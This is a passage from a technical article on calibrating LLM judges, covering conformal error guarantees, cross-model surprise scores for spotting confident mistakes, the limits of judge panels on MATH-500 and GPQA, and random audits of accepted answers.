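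Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches for the best pair using the same calibration data. Trying many pairs makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. The correction can require many more verdicts. Supporting a 20% limit at 95% confidence takes 14 verdicts without an error for a single pair, but 55 if the search covers 10,000 pairs.

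This guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of accepted answers on their own, because it limits the error rate across "true" and "false" verdicts together. Suppose a judge gives 100 confident verdicts, of which 90 are correct rejections and 10 are wrong acceptances. Only 10% of its verdicts are wrong, but every answer it accepted is wrong. A developer who wants to guarantee the accuracy of accepted answers should calibrate on the acceptances alone.

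Other recent work tries to reduce abstentions or extend the guarantee to new settings. *SCOPE* (2026) notes that earlier methods often meet their error limits by refusing to judge a large share of cases, and proposes a different way to calibrate the threshold. It assumes calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) sets the threshold for a group of judges instead of one. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two candidates by narrowing them to a smaller set, then picking one only if confidence is high enough.

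### Mistakes that nobody doubts

All these methods escalate only when confidence is low, so they miss confident verdicts that are wrong. In Badshah and colleagues' system, the judge never searches the web when it is confident, even if one search would have exposed its mistake. Calibration can keep the share of such errors below a chosen level, but it can't identify which verdicts are wrong.

A second model can catch some of them. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model finds another's answer. The second model reads the question and the answer without writing anything. At each of the answer's $T$ tokens, it gives a probability $p_t$ to the token that the first model chose. The score is

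$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

For a one-token answer, the score is 1 divided by the probability the second model gave that token, so a probability of 50% gives a score of 2 and a probability of 1% gives a score of 100. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability, which flagged the mistake.

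On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score separated wrong answers from correct ones with an average ROC-AUC of 0.73 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Two models of similar size from different families could do better, and one pair reached 0.90.

The advantage was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 0.62 compared with 0.58. Having the second model solve the problem and compare the two answers worked far better there, scoring 0.90 on the pairs of models in that comparison. Solving a problem takes more computation than reading an answer, but the extra computation seems worthwhile for calculations.

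The second model's surprise is a useful signal only when that model doesn't make the same mistake. Gorbett and Jana found that surprise rose sharply when only the first model was wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to one set of trivia questions, the ROC-AUC was 0.42, worse than chance, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions, and the researchers suggest that both models had similar gaps in their knowledge.

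The study used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current systems. Computing the score requires no labels, but a developer still needs labelled answers to decide how much surprise should trigger a review.

Adding judges doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, received votes from at least six of eight judges. A rule that accepted any answer with at least six votes would therefore have a false acceptance rate of about 33%.

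Extra votes can even make acceptances less reliable. Suppose half of the candidates are wrong, and half of the wrong ones are persuasive enough to fool each judge 70% of the time, while the rest never fool a judge. Each judge accepts 95% of correct candidates. A single judge then accepts 35% of the wrong candidates, and 73% of the accepted candidates are correct. A majority vote of a very large panel accepts every correct candidate but also every persuasive wrong one, so the share that is correct falls to 67%. Iyengar shows that, given enough draws, more votes lower this share whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

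If a system escalates only the outputs that its judges score with low confidence, reviewers won't see mistakes that every judge accepts with high confidence. The simplest way to find some of these mistakes is to also review a random sample of accepted outputs, whatever their scores. Labels from escalated cases can't replace this sample, because they cover only the low-confidence outputs.

Suppose a system accepts 10,000 answers a month, and 100 of them are wrong in ways that no trigger detects. A review of 300 randomly chosen answers would find about three of these, with a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the costs used above, the review would cost 1,500, and correcting three answers would save only 150.

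Finding out why the answers were wrong brings the larger benefit. If all three relied on a page headed "Selected publications", the developer can recheck every accepted answer that cites such a page and add a must-have item requiring at least one other kind of source.
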